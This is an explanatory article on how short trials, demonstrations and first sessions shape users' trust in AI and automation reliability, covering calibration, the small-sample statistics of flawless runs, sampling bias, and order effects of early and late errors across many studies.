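# How Short Hands-On Exposure Shapes User Beliefs About AI Reliability

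## What does it mean to be right about an AI system's reliability?

Researchers in psychology and engineering who study trust in automation ask how people come to rely on machines that sometimes fail, and whether they rely on them too much or too little. Early work dealt with autopilots and factory controllers, and researchers now apply the same ideas to driving assistance, chatbots and coding tools. One practical question is what people learn from a brief first encounter, since many decide how closely to watch a system after a demonstration, a free trial or a first day of use.

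A bookkeeper spends one afternoon trying an AI system that copies figures from suppliers' invoices into the accounts. The bookkeeper feeds in twelve invoices, compares every entry with the paper and finds no mistakes. On Monday the bookkeeper starts using the system for real work, about 500 invoices a month, and has to decide how many entries to check. The system would save hardly any time if the bookkeeper checked them all, but checking none makes sense only if it is as good as it looked.

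### Reliability, trust and calibration

Reliability, in the sense that matters to the bookkeeper, is how often a system does a given task correctly under given conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, uses a definition from an international standard: the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The effect of those conditions is easy to miss in a short trial. Suppose the system reads 95% of printed invoices correctly but only 35% of handwritten ones, and three quarters of the firm's invoices are printed. Its reliability at this firm is then 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.80, or 80%. A firm with no handwritten invoices would get 95% from the same software.

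An average success rate also doesn't show whether an agent keeps failing on the same tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, to cover consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures. It measures consistency by running each task many times, computing (2*p* − 1)² from the task's success rate *p*, and averaging the result over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in eight runs out of ten on every task scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds on four tasks in five and always fails on the fifth scores 1, although both are right 80% of the time. Users can learn to avoid the tasks that the second agent always fails, but they can't learn from practice which of the first agent's runs will go wrong.

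*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most later researchers adopted this definition. Reliance is what the user then does, such as accepting an output, handing over a task or ceasing to check. Lee and See give examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

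Calibration is the match between a user's belief or reliance and the system's actual reliability. Overtrust means believing the system is more reliable than it is, and undertrust (Lee and See call this "distrust") means believing it is less reliable than it is.

Trust can rise while calibration gets worse. Suppose a colleague had told the bookkeeper that the system reads about three invoices in four correctly. The bookkeeper starts out believing 75%, five points below the true 80%. After twelve correct readings the belief is 95%, so trust has risen by twenty points and the error has tripled to fifteen. If the bookkeeper now checks one entry in ten at random, about 90 of the 100 wrong entries in a month go into the accounts unseen. Had the colleague said 40%, the same twelve readings and the same final belief would have cut the error from forty points to fifteen. A rise in trust alone therefore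 does not show whether the user's belief has become more accurate. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise treats calibration as a matter of whether trust tracks what the system can do under the conditions users actually meet, which a high or low overall score does not establish.

The bookkeeper's figure of 95% is exactly right for printed invoices but sixty points too high for handwritten ones, so a single figure is too coarse. In Lee and See's terms, trust has good *resolution* if it distinguishes finely between levels of capability, and high *functional specificity* if it attaches to particular functions of a system instead of to the whole. *Temporal specificity* is the same idea applied to changes from moment to moment. The bookkeeper lacks an adequate mental model, meaning an understanding of what the system does, how it works and where it fails. The current model leaves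 out handwriting. One sentence from a colleague about handwriting could correct this without lowering the bookkeeper's trust in the system for printed invoices.

### Where trust comes from

Users have expectations before their first session. *Trust in automation* (Hoff and Bashir, 2015) reviews 101 papers containing 127 studies and sorts the influences on trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. *The more you know* (Kraus, Scholz and colleagues, 2019) describes a division within the learned layer that matters a good deal for short exposure. *Initial learned trust* comes from what a person knows about a system before using it, and *dynamic learned trust* builds up during use. The bookkeeper therefore starts with a general readiness to trust machines and a view of this system based on the colleague's remark, and using the system that afternoon may change that view.

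The remaining layer, situational trust, depends on immediate circumstances, such as the weather during a drive or the user's self-confidence. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in automated vehicles*, consider it hard to separate from learned trust, because people form their general view of a system from particular situations. They prefer a simpler distinction between the expectations people have before use and the calibration that happens through use.

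People disposed to trust others are not more gullible, according to the research that Lee and See review, and some of it suggests that they judge trustworthiness better. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found a similar pattern with machines when they measured people's tendency to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants with a high tendency toward complacency caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people adjust better to what a system can do. This possibility is a reason not to equate a trusting temperament with overtrust.

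People can form initial trust in a system without any contact with it. Lee and See point to reputation and gossip as sources. Cui, Tu and Itoh (2023), in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, asked 206 Japanese drivers to imagine that various car makers sold a fully self-driving car. None of the car makers did, so the drivers' trust in these cars could not have come from driving them. Drivers who trusted a brand also tended to trust its imaginary car, with a standardised coefficient of 0.65. They answered the questions about trust in each brand and trust in its car one after the other, which probably strengthened the link somewhat. Cui and colleagues also cite an experiment with an automatic weapons detector, in which people who trusted the device more on first impression still trusted it more after using it.

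A user relies on the system in some situation, watches what happens and adjusts their mental model of it, which affects their next decision to rely on it. In two driving-simulator experiments, Kraus and colleagues found that trust rose during a first drive for as long as nothing went wrong. This loop gives users no information about situations they never encounter. Walker and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure experience by the range of distinct situations a person has met, not by hours or kilometres. On their view, a driver who has followed the same wide motorway curve a hundred times is still inexperienced. Drivers may even forget limits they once read about if those limits never show up on the road, as Beggiato and colleagues found with adaptive cruise control.

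### Who picks the tasks

If the range of tasks a user sees matters more than the time they spend, then the important feature of any short exposure is who chooses the tasks. Short exposure here means first-hand use lasting from minutes to about a month, and its common forms differ a lot in who makes that choice.

In a demonstration, the seller chooses the examples, knows where the system is strong, and can arrange favorable conditions, such as clean scans, a quiet road or a rehearsed question. This need not be dishonest. A salesperson who demonstrates a system on twelve printed invoices shows something true about how it handles printed invoices. The audience makes a mistake if it assumes those invoices are a representative sample of its own documents.

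In a free trial, the user chooses the tasks instead of the seller, within the seller's limits on the trial's length and features. People trying out a tool may use whatever is nearest. The bookkeeper's twelve invoices, for example, could easily have been a neat pile from one large supplier. People may also ask a trick question that they would never ask at work, and some will hold back the difficult or confidential cases that they most need to know about.

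In an ordinary first session, the user's work determines which tasks the system is given. The bookkeeper processes whatever came in the post, and on average three invoices in twelve will be handwritten. This is the closest of these to a fair sample, though only of that day's work, so a first session in March contains nothing from the year-end accounts. Errors may also go unnoticed, which is often less of a problem in demonstrations. The bookkeeper compared each entry with the paper during the afternoon trial, but someone with a day's work to finish may not, and users count the errors they miss as successes. How many tasks even a fair sample needs to give a useful estimate of reliability is a separate, statistical question.

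### How researchers measure belief and reliance

Researchers mostly find out what users believe by asking them. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) catalogued thirty measures and found that the most common was a questionnaire the researchers had written themselves, often a single item on how much the participant trusts the system. The most popular validated scale is a twelve-item checklist, though later studies found it biased towards positive answers.

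A trust rating can show that trust went up after a trial, but not that it is now too high, because a rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular error rate. Experimenters can partly address this by setting the reliability themselves. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) includes an experiment that gave people systems of 60, 70, 80 or 90% reliability and asked how far they trusted them. If ratings rise with reliability, people are telling better systems from worse ones, which is closer to resolution than to calibration. A more direct method is to ask people how many of the next hundred invoices, for example, the system will read correctly, then subtract the true number from their estimate. Kohn and colleagues reasonably caution against using such estimates as the only measure of trust, since an estimate of competence leaves out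 much of the attitude, but estimates are better than ratings for judging whether a belief is right.

Researchers have to measure reliance by observing behaviour. They count how often people accept a recommendation, leave an automatic controller running, double-check the system's work or take back control. In cars, they also track the driver's eyes. Level 2 driving assistance controls both steering and speed, as when adaptive cruise control and lane centring run together, but the driver must supervise it at all times and remains fully responsible for the driving. Time spent looking away from the road is therefore a form of reliance, and it is unsafe if the driver needs to intervene at that moment.

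A plain count of accepted answers can mislead, too. Two people might each accept 80 of 100 answers from a system that is 80% reliable. If one accepts exactly the 80 correct answers and the other accepts at random, the second person takes about 64 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. Yet both have the same reliance rate, which seems to match the system's reliability. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, and holds that trust scores do not reveal whether either is happening. Raees and Papangelis found only 22 studies since 2018 that met their criteria, which included an objective measure of appropriate reliance. Many other experiments measure only agreement. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used the number of times a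 user follows an AI prediction to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, although these are different ideas.

People's reported trust in a system can differ from their use of it for ordinary reasons. *Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) gives the example of a driver who says they trust the car's navigation system to find the best route at rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. Lee and See explain such cases by separating belief, attitude, intention and behaviour. Other factors can affect each step from belief to behaviour. An operator may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Someone with too much to do may accept outputs without trusting them much. Self-confidence also matters. In the experiments reported in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025),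 people who doubted their own planning ability followed the AI's advice more closely, even after accounting for their confidence in the AI.

People who trust an AI system more tend to rely on it more, but the connection is loose. In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), trust scores correlated at 0.425 with following the AI's recommendations, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in following. Participants who trusted the AI less also used the underlying evidence more. The gap between trust and reliance was wider among the students interviewed in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), who complained that AI systems made up facts and were weak at mathematics but still relied on them heavily.

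How well a study measures trust also depends on which decision it examines. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot and used the fifth to test how far they relied on it. The fifth question was the one participants had felt least sure of in the first two experiments, and one they had answered confidently in two later experiments. People who are only guessing may follow an adviser they doubt, so following the chatbot on an unsure answer is weaker evidence of trust than giving up a confident one. Participants rated the chatbot in a survey after the last decision, so their ratings may not reflect what they thought while deciding.

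## How much can a short trial reveal about reliability?

Even an ideal user, who notices every error, forgets none and reasons correctly about chance, would learn fairly little about a system's reliability in an afternoon. This holds even if the system fails equally often on every task and one failure doesn't change the chance of another. Real trials break these assumptions, usually in ways that leave the user knowing less.

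### What a flawless run rules out

If a system fails on a fraction *f* of tasks, it gets one task right with probability 1 − *f* and *n* tasks in a row with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The larger *f* is, the harder it is to explain a flawless run as luck. A common convention is to reject any failure rate that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *f* gives the highest failure rate that survives:

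*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for all but very short runs the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. After 20 flawless answers, the exact bound is 13.9%, and the shortcut gives 15%. The user can therefore rule out a failure rate of one in five, but not one in eight.

The bookkeeper's twelve clean invoices put an upper bound of 22% on the failure rate, which does not rule out the true rate of 20%. The chance of twelve clean invoices in a row was 7% if they were a representative mix of the firm's invoices, and 54% if all twelve were printed.

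| Flawless tasks in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible | Chance that a system failing 1% of the time does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 95% |
| 12 | 22% | 89% |
| 20 | 14% | 82% |
| 100 | 3% | 37% |
| 299 | 1% | 5% |

Short trials are good at exposing bad systems but poor at separating good systems from very good ones. A system that fails half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing 20 tasks without failure. That chance is 82% for a system that fails 1% of the time and 98% for one that fails 0.1% of the time, so a flawless run hardly favours either of these two. Yet on 500 invoices a month, the system with the 1% failure rate makes about five mistakes, while the one with the 0.1% rate makes about one every two months.

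### Starting from a prior

The bound allows any failure rate from zero to 13.9% but does not show which rates are more probable. To judge that, the user needs a prior, meaning a belief held before the trial about the system's reliability. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the trial results to give a posterior, the belief after the trial.

The simplest version uses a family of curves called Beta distributions. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each success adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*. Under the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), every reliability from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Twenty successes with no failures turn it into Beta(21, 1), which has a mean of 21/22, or 95.5%. A user with this posterior should put the chance that the next 20 answers are also flawless at only 21/41, or 51%.

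The more firmly someone holds a prior belief, the less a short trial should change it. The bookkeeper started at 75% on a colleague's word. If that remark counts as much as four invoices, the prior is Beta(3, 1), and twelve successes raise the mean to 15/16, or 94%. If the colleague had used the system for months and the remark counts as much as forty invoices, the prior is Beta(30, 10), and the same successes raise the mean only to 42/52, or 81%. The bookkeeper's jump from 75% to 95% was therefore reasonable only if the colleague's opinion counted for very little. People depart measurably from this rule, but it gives a standard for what they could have concluded.

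### Rare failures on the road

The problem is harder for drivers because the failures that matter most to them are rare. Here, a dangerous failure is one that would cause a crash unless the driver stepped in. If such failures occur at random, on average once every *M* miles, the chance of encountering none in *d* miles is e^(−*d*/*M*). Over 1,000 miles, a driver has a 37% chance of encountering no dangerous failures if they occur on average once every 1,000 miles, and a 90% chance if they occur once every 10,000.

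If the driver starts out thinking these two rates are equally likely, 1,000 uneventful miles raise the probability of the safer rate from 50% to 71%. That is hardly enough to justify looking away from the road. To rule out a failure rate above one per 10,000 miles at the conventional 5% significance level, the driver would need about 30,000 miles without a dangerous failure, which would take two and a half years at 1,000 miles a month. A single close call before then would weaken the case for the safer rate.

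These calculations also treat every mile as an independent sample, so they overstate how much a driver learns by repeating the same commute. Walker and colleagues' objection to counting kilometres implies this too.

### Errors that users miss

Real users don't notice every error. Suppose a system gets 10% of its answers wrong and users notice only 30% of the errors they encounter. In 20 answers, 12% of users (0.9²⁰) encounter no errors. Each answer has a 3% chance of containing an error that the user notices, so 54% of users (0.97²⁰) notice none. The difference is the 42% of users who encountered at least one error but noticed none. They make up more than three quarters of the users whose session seemed error-free.

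Missed errors also weaken the bound on the error rate. If a user notices no errors in twenty answers, we can rule out a rate of *noticed* errors above 13.9% with 95% confidence. But if the user notices only 30% of errors, the true error rate could be as high as 46%. The 30% is only an illustration, although chatbot users do miss errors.

A longer trial doesn't fix this. After 10,000 answers, the same user would have noticed errors in about 3% of them and would be very sure that the system was 97% reliable, when it is actually 90% reliable. The user needs ground-truth feedback, which means finding out after a decision whether the answer was correct. Reliable feedback on even a small sample of answers would help the user estimate how many errors they miss.

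### Tasks that are not a fair sample

A trial supports conclusions only about the kind of task it contains. If the bookkeeper had tried 20 printed invoices and found no mistakes, the failure rate on printed invoices could still be as high as 13.9%. The failure rate on handwritten invoices, which the trial didn't include, could be anything up to 100%. Since a quarter of the firm's invoices are handwritten, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.75 × 13.9% + 0.25 × 100%, or 35%.

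The evidence is weaker still if the seller picks examples by their results. Suppose a seller runs a system on 60 documents in advance and shows customers 20 that came out right. A system with 95% reliability would almost certainly produce at least 20 correct results, but so would one with 50% reliability. The examples are therefore almost useless for telling the two systems apart, yet a customer who mistook them for a random sample would conclude that the failure rate was probably below 14%.

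The same fault appears in business and self-help writing. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* mentions a 2018 *New York Times* article on the morning habits of 300 "high achievers". A reader can't tell from such a list how many people kept the same habits and achieved little.

Watching a smooth performance can raise confidence even when viewers learn almost nothing from it. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane without complications became more confident that they could land one themselves, although an experienced commercial pilot had judged the video useless as instruction. The researchers suggest that a difficult landing might have drawn viewers' attention to their lack of skill. The experiments measured people's confidence in their own flying rather than in a machine, so the result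 is only suggestive for product demonstrations.

Curious beginners don't test a chatbot on a fair sample of tasks, even though they have no reason to favor it. They may ask trick questions, which can leave them with too low an opinion of how it handles ordinary requests. They may also ask about subjects they know well, because they can check the answers. If the chatbot does better on well-known subjects than on obscure ones, these questions are likely to leave them with too high an opinion. It is hard to say in advance whether a beginner's own choice of tasks will make the chatbot seem more or less reliable than it is.

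### Rare events in small samples

Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, studied how people use small samples they collect themselves. They gave 100 students in Israel choices between two options, at least one of them a gamble. Half the students read the odds. The other half could press each of two buttons as often as they liked, seeing one outcome per press, before making a single choice for real money.

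One of the six problems resembles the bookkeeper's. Participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points, which is a bit like the steady effort of checking every entry, or take a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, slightly more than the certain loss. Of the students who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned from the buttons. Twelve of the 25 students who used the buttons had seen the big loss less often than its true probability implied, and all twelve gambled, while only six of the other thirteen did.

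The students could press the buttons as many times as they liked, but the median participant stopped after 15 draws, or about seven per button. Across the six problems, 78% of participants saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. Small samples tend to underrepresent rare events even when the sampling is fair. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of 1,000 people who each draw 20 times from a distribution where an event has a 10% chance. On average they see the event twice, which matches its true rate, but 392 people see it once or never, 285 see it twice, and 323 see it more often. More people will therefore underestimate how common the event is than overestimate it.

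Researchers disagree about whether sampling error explains the whole effect. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, attribute the view that it does to Fox and Hadar, and argue that there is another cause. Hertwig and colleagues had also found signs of a second cause. The later half of a participant's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with only 59% for the earlier half. People who rely on their latest few outcomes will usually neglect a rare event, because those outcomes seldom include it.

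The disagreement matters for judging how useful a longer trial would be. More tasks would make an unrepresentative sample less likely, but a user who relies mostly on the last few outcomes could still neglect rare failures after hundreds of tasks. Such a user might even state the failure rate correctly if asked. "Underweighting" describes how people choose, and Hertwig and colleagues point out that people can estimate a probability accurately and still choose as if it were lower. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about how much users will rely on an AI than about how reliable they believe it is.

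### Quitting after a bad start

People trying out an AI system choose as they go, unlike the students with the buttons, who finished sampling before they chose. Someone who stops using the system therefore stops learning about it. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) showed that repeating what has worked produces a bias against options that at first look worse than they are. They called this the hot stove effect and found that it works against new and risky options in particular.

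If a large group of users each try a system with a 10% error rate five times and notice every error, 41% of them will see at least one error (1 − 0.9⁵). Most of these users will see exactly one, which looks like an error rate of 20%. The other 59% will see none, which looks like a rate of zero. After the five tries, the group's average estimate is exactly right because the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

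Now suppose everyone who ran into an error quits and everyone else carries on. Those who carry on eventually run into errors too, and their estimates rise towards 10%. The quitters get no more evidence, so their estimates still average 24%. The average for the whole group settles at about 16%, even though everyone counted correctly.

*On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain's remark about a cat that jumps on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones as well. It contrasts this effect, which leads people to overweight the worst outcomes, with reliance on small samples, which leads them to underweight rare events. A free-trial user's impression of reliability depends heavily on whether a failure occurs in the first few tries. Denrell and March found that people can reduce the hot stove bias by adapting more slowly, but slow adapters also stay longer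 with options that really are poor.

Users can come to underestimate an AI's reliability without quitting altogether. In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell (2024) considers learners who take smaller samples of things they have come to like less. In one example, the true average payoff is zero, and a learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if the first two averaged above zero but only one more if they averaged below. If the later draws average zero, a first average of +1 shrinks to 1/6, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. About 59% of these learners end up with an estimate below the true average.

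Correct Bayesian updating removes the error on average, but Denrell proves that when the prior and the payoffs are both normally distributed, most perfectly rational learners still finish with estimates below the average they started from. A minority finish above it by a larger margin.

Denrell also proves that the bias reverses when people take *larger* samples after a bad start, so their averages end up too high. This may be closer to what happens with automation, where users learn about errors by checking and a good first impression gives them a reason to stop. In a version of the example where nobody quits, the 59% who saw no error stop checking, while the other 41% check every answer from then on. The first group's estimated error rate stays at zero and the second group's settles near 10%, for an average of about 4%. The same system and the same first five answers can therefore leave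 a group of users with too little trust or too much, depending on what they do next.

### Beginners' confidence

Users also have to judge whether each answer is right, and beginners are often too sure of their judgement. In *Overconfidence among beginners*, Sanchez and Dunning (2018) tracked people's confidence as they learned an unfamiliar task. In four of their six studies, participants did tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms that were helpful but not conclusive. In the diagnosis task, they were told after each case whether they were right.

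Participants began cautiously, but after only a few cases their confidence rose sharply, well above their accuracy. Sanchez and Dunning call this a "beginner's bubble" and attribute it to faulty theories that participants built on very little evidence. Confidence then levelled off for a while as accuracy slowly improved, and later began to climb again. The other two studies found a similar pattern in financial literacy, where self-rated knowledge jumped in young adulthood while actual knowledge rose slowly with age.

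In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, Hong, Son and Kim (2026) measured a related effect by asking 86 students to diagnose real illnesses, choosing from four options as more symptoms appeared. One group had no preparation, another studied a sheet of diseases and symptoms for five minutes, and a third kept the sheet throughout. Once all the symptoms had appeared, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 23 percentage points in the unprepared group, 37 points in the five-minute group and 3 points in the group with the sheet.

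Part of that gap arose because the five-minute group was about nine points less accurate than either of the others. The third group could look things up, so its good calibration doesn't show that longer study would have corrected the overconfidence. In a second experiment with the same students, however, the groups were about equally accurate, and the five-minute group was still the most overconfident.

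Both sets of experiments measured people's confidence in their own diagnoses, not in a machine. The results are relevant to AI trials if beginners are similarly overconfident about spotting a system's errors, which neither set tested. An overconfident user who noticed no errors in a short session would assume there were none and see little reason to continue. Students in the second experiment could ask for more symptoms before settling on a diagnosis. After their first diagnosis, those who had studied the sheet for five minutes did so 42% of the time, compared with 60% in each of the other groups.

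## Do early successes and errors count for more than later ones?

If a system's reliability never changes, a failure on the first task and a failure on the twentieth are equally good evidence about it. In the Beta calculation, three errors in twenty answers add three to *b* wherever they fall. An ideal user would consider order only if the system might have changed, for instance after a software update, because recent results would then better describe the current version. Psychologists call extra weight on the first items in a series a primacy effect, and on the last items a recency effect.

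Researchers test whether order matters by giving people the same outputs, or at least the same number of errors, in different orders. Early errors lowered trust more in several experiments with decision aids, but late errors lowered it more in experiments with a robot arm and a threat detector. The results differ partly because the researchers asked people for their opinions at different times.

### Forty insects in two orders

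In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) showed people 40 photographs of insects and spiders. Each came with a name from a simulated image classifier and a highlighted patch meant to explain the answer. The classifier got 19 names right and 21 wrong, an accuracy of 47.5%. About half of the 111 participants in the analysis had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology. The rest, mostly computing students, knew little about insects. Within each group, some people saw all the correct names first and others all the wrong ones. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five images and estimated the system's accuracy at the end.

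Order changed the experts' average trust but not the novices'. The interaction between expertise and order accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation left after setting aside the other factors (partial eta squared of about 0.20). Experts who saw correct names first started with high trust and lowered it as the errors mounted, and 21 of these 28 described doing so. Experts who saw the errors first started with low trust that hardly changed, although the last 19 names were all correct. Only 8 of these 27 reported any rise in trust, while 11 said they had never trusted the system and 5 said their trust had fallen. One noticed the system had improved but still distrusted it because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

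Nourani and colleagues interpret this as the lasting effect of a first impression. But the average ratings would have differed even if nobody was biased. Imagine a participant who recognises every error and simply reports the share of correct names so far:

| Images seen | Correct names first | Wrong names first |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 40 | 48% | 48% |

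This perfect counter would report an average of 80% in one order and 17% in the other across the eight points at which participants rated their trust. A gap in average trust is therefore poor evidence that anyone gave the early images too much weight.

The final estimate of accuracy is a better test because by then everyone had seen the same 40 names. The experts' estimates still depended on the order (p < 0.001), and those who had seen the correct names first estimated higher accuracy. This is a real primacy effect, though a smaller one, with a partial eta squared of about 0.11 for the interaction. The evidence from a trust questionnaire at the end was weaker still, as the overall effect of order just missed significance (p = 0.055).

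The novices overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders. They mostly couldn't tell a wrong name from a right one, so early errors didn't give them a bad first impression. The experts did show an order effect, possibly because their expertise let them recognise the errors. Nourani and colleagues suspect that novices would react like the experts if the task let them recognise the errors themselves.

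### Meeting the strengths or the weaknesses first

Outside the laboratory, a system's errors tend to cluster on certain kinds of task, so the order of a user's tasks can determine whether they see those errors early or late. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, varied the order of tasks in an experiment. Participants had to decide whether people in cooking videos were following a set of kitchen policies, using a tool that searches the videos for particular actions and objects. Each policy drew on either a strength or a weakness of the tool. Some participants began with the policies it handled well, and others with those it handled badly.

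People who saw the tool's strengths first made significantly more mistakes on the task because they tended to accept its wrong answers. They still came away with a more accurate idea of what it could do, but knowing what a system does well doesn't help much with recognising when it goes wrong. People who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer mistakes, but they underestimated the tool.

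The experiment also varied whether participants saw explanations of the tool's answers, to test whether these would counteract a first impression. Nourani and colleagues' main finding concerns the order of the policies rather than the explanations. The insect study gives some reason to doubt that explanations correct first impressions. Every participant in that study saw an explanation with every image, and the experts' order effect still appeared. Participants also tended to consult the explanation more when they thought the system was wrong than when they thought it was right. If that holds generally, users with the most favorable first impressions will read the explanations least.

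In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) found a related drop in reliance among 234 participants. An exercise in debugging an AI system, designed to help people rely on it appropriately, made them rely on it less, possibly because it exposed the system's weaknesses early.

### How long does one early error matter?

Putting all the errors at one end is a strong but unusual test. Other researchers have moved a single error instead. *When Algorithms Err* (Kim, Yang and Zhang, 2023) reports two experiments comparing a substantial error soon after people started using a predictive algorithm with one after extended use. The early error caused a large and persistent fall in reliance, while the late one caused a smaller fall, and people soon went back to relying on the algorithm.

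The timing of the error had no significant effect when users had more control over how to use the predictions. This may be because people who can adjust a prediction can respond to a bad error without abandoning the algorithm, which is the only response available to people who must accept or reject the prediction as it is. If so, early errors should do less lasting harm with software that lets people edit its output, as the bookkeeper's invoice reader does, than with software that acts by itself.

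The effect of an early error did not last in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), in which 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, each before and after receiving an algorithm's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, and recovered quickly each time. Reliance fell significantly only after the early error, and it also recovered. Both studies therefore found that people's behaviour reacts more to an early error than to a late one.

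A stronger reaction to an early error is a bias only if it lasts. For a user who starts with a uniform prior over the AI's reliability, an error on the first answer lowers expected reliability from 50% to 33%, a drop of 17 points. An error after ten correct answers lowers it from 92% to 85%, a drop of 7 points. But after 13 correct answers and one error, in whatever order, expected reliability is 87.5%. The stronger immediate reaction that Kahr and colleagues found is therefore consistent with good reasoning, and so is the recovery. The persistent fall in reliance that Kim and colleagues found is harder to defend.

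*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) largely removed one possible reason for such effects to persist, the hot stove effect, in which people who turn away from an algorithm stop finding out how good it is. Participants played Rock–Paper–Scissors in sets of 50 rounds. In the later sets, they made a provisional choice, saw advice from an algorithm that had learned to exploit patterns in human play, and then either switched or kept their own choice. After each round they learned the result and what the other choice would have brought, so they could judge the advice even when they hadn't followed it.

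Even with this complete feedback, participants underused the advice, particularly when the algorithm made early errors, and used it more after early successes. Rejecting the advice once made people more likely to reject it again, while their reaction to accepting it depended on how the round had gone. An early error may therefore have a lasting effect partly by starting a habit of refusal, even without a lasting false belief. Because the errors arose during play, this experiment separates timing from overall accuracy less cleanly than the others.

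### A second session after a bad first one

Most of these experiments took place in one sitting, but people trying a real product can return to it another day. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, ran three sessions, each two days apart. In each session, participants searched a housing website twice for the one house out of twelve that met every requirement, and earned a small bonus for finding it. They could look through the houses themselves or press a button for a suggestion. Within a session, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and eight groups of about 25 people each got a different sequence of good and bad sessions. Participants filled in a twelve-item trust scale after every session.

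Tolmeijer and colleagues found that people who got good advice in the first of three sessions and bad advice in the next two reported more trust on average than people who got bad advice in the first two and good advice in the third (p = 0.013). Good advice in only the first session raised average trust above that of a group that got bad advice every time, but good advice in only the third session did not. They conclude that making a good first impression matters more than repairing trust later.

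These comparisons have the same weakness as the average ratings in the insect study. They average trust over all three sessions, including ratings people gave before the good session. Someone who correctly tracked the share of good sessions so far would average 61% over the three ratings when the good session came first (100%, 50% and 33%) and 11% when it came last (0%, 0% and 33%). Ratings from the end of the third session alone would be a fairer test of whether the first impression lasted.

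The evidence that trust recovers is stronger because it comes from following the same people over time. In the group that had a bad first session and two good ones, trust rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. Among the groups with one bad session and two good ones, the timing of the bad session made no significant difference to average trust. Tolmeijer and colleagues suggest that people may forgive a bad start if the system seems to be learning. Taking order into account in this way would be reasonable, provided the system really is improving and has not just moved on to easier tasks.

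Behaviour also recovered. In the third session, after opening a correct suggestion, people who had received only bad advice until then submitted it in 67% of cases on the first search and 73% on the second. The figures for people who had received good advice throughout were 84% and 89%. Participants could click on a suggested house to see whether it met the requirements, so they could accept a right answer from a system they didn't trust. A bad first session harms users less when checking is this easy.

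The experiment may still understate the damage a bad start does outside the laboratory. Of the 255 people in the first session, 203 completed all three, and the analysis included only those 203. Returning participants also received an extra pound per session. A disappointed free-trial user gets no such payment and may never return for the second session that would have repaired the impression.

### Studies in which late errors hurt more

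In *Recency Bias in Task Performance History Affects Perceptions of Robot Competence*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues (2024) showed 53 people six videos of a robot arm collecting parts for a small table. The arm succeeded in two, partly succeeded in two and failed in two. One group saw the failures first, another in the middle and a third last. After each video, participants rated how competent the robot had been in it. They then played a short memory game as a distraction before rating the robot overall.

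The ratings after each video averaged about the same in all three groups, so order did not change how people perceived each performance. But it did change their overall trust, which averaged 2.59 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the failures came last, 3.68 when they came first and 3.65 when they came in the middle. The partial eta squared is about 0.16, which is large for such a small change in procedure, although the estimate is rough because each group had fewer than 20 people. Failures at the start lowered trust no more than failures in the middle, so there was no sign of primacy.

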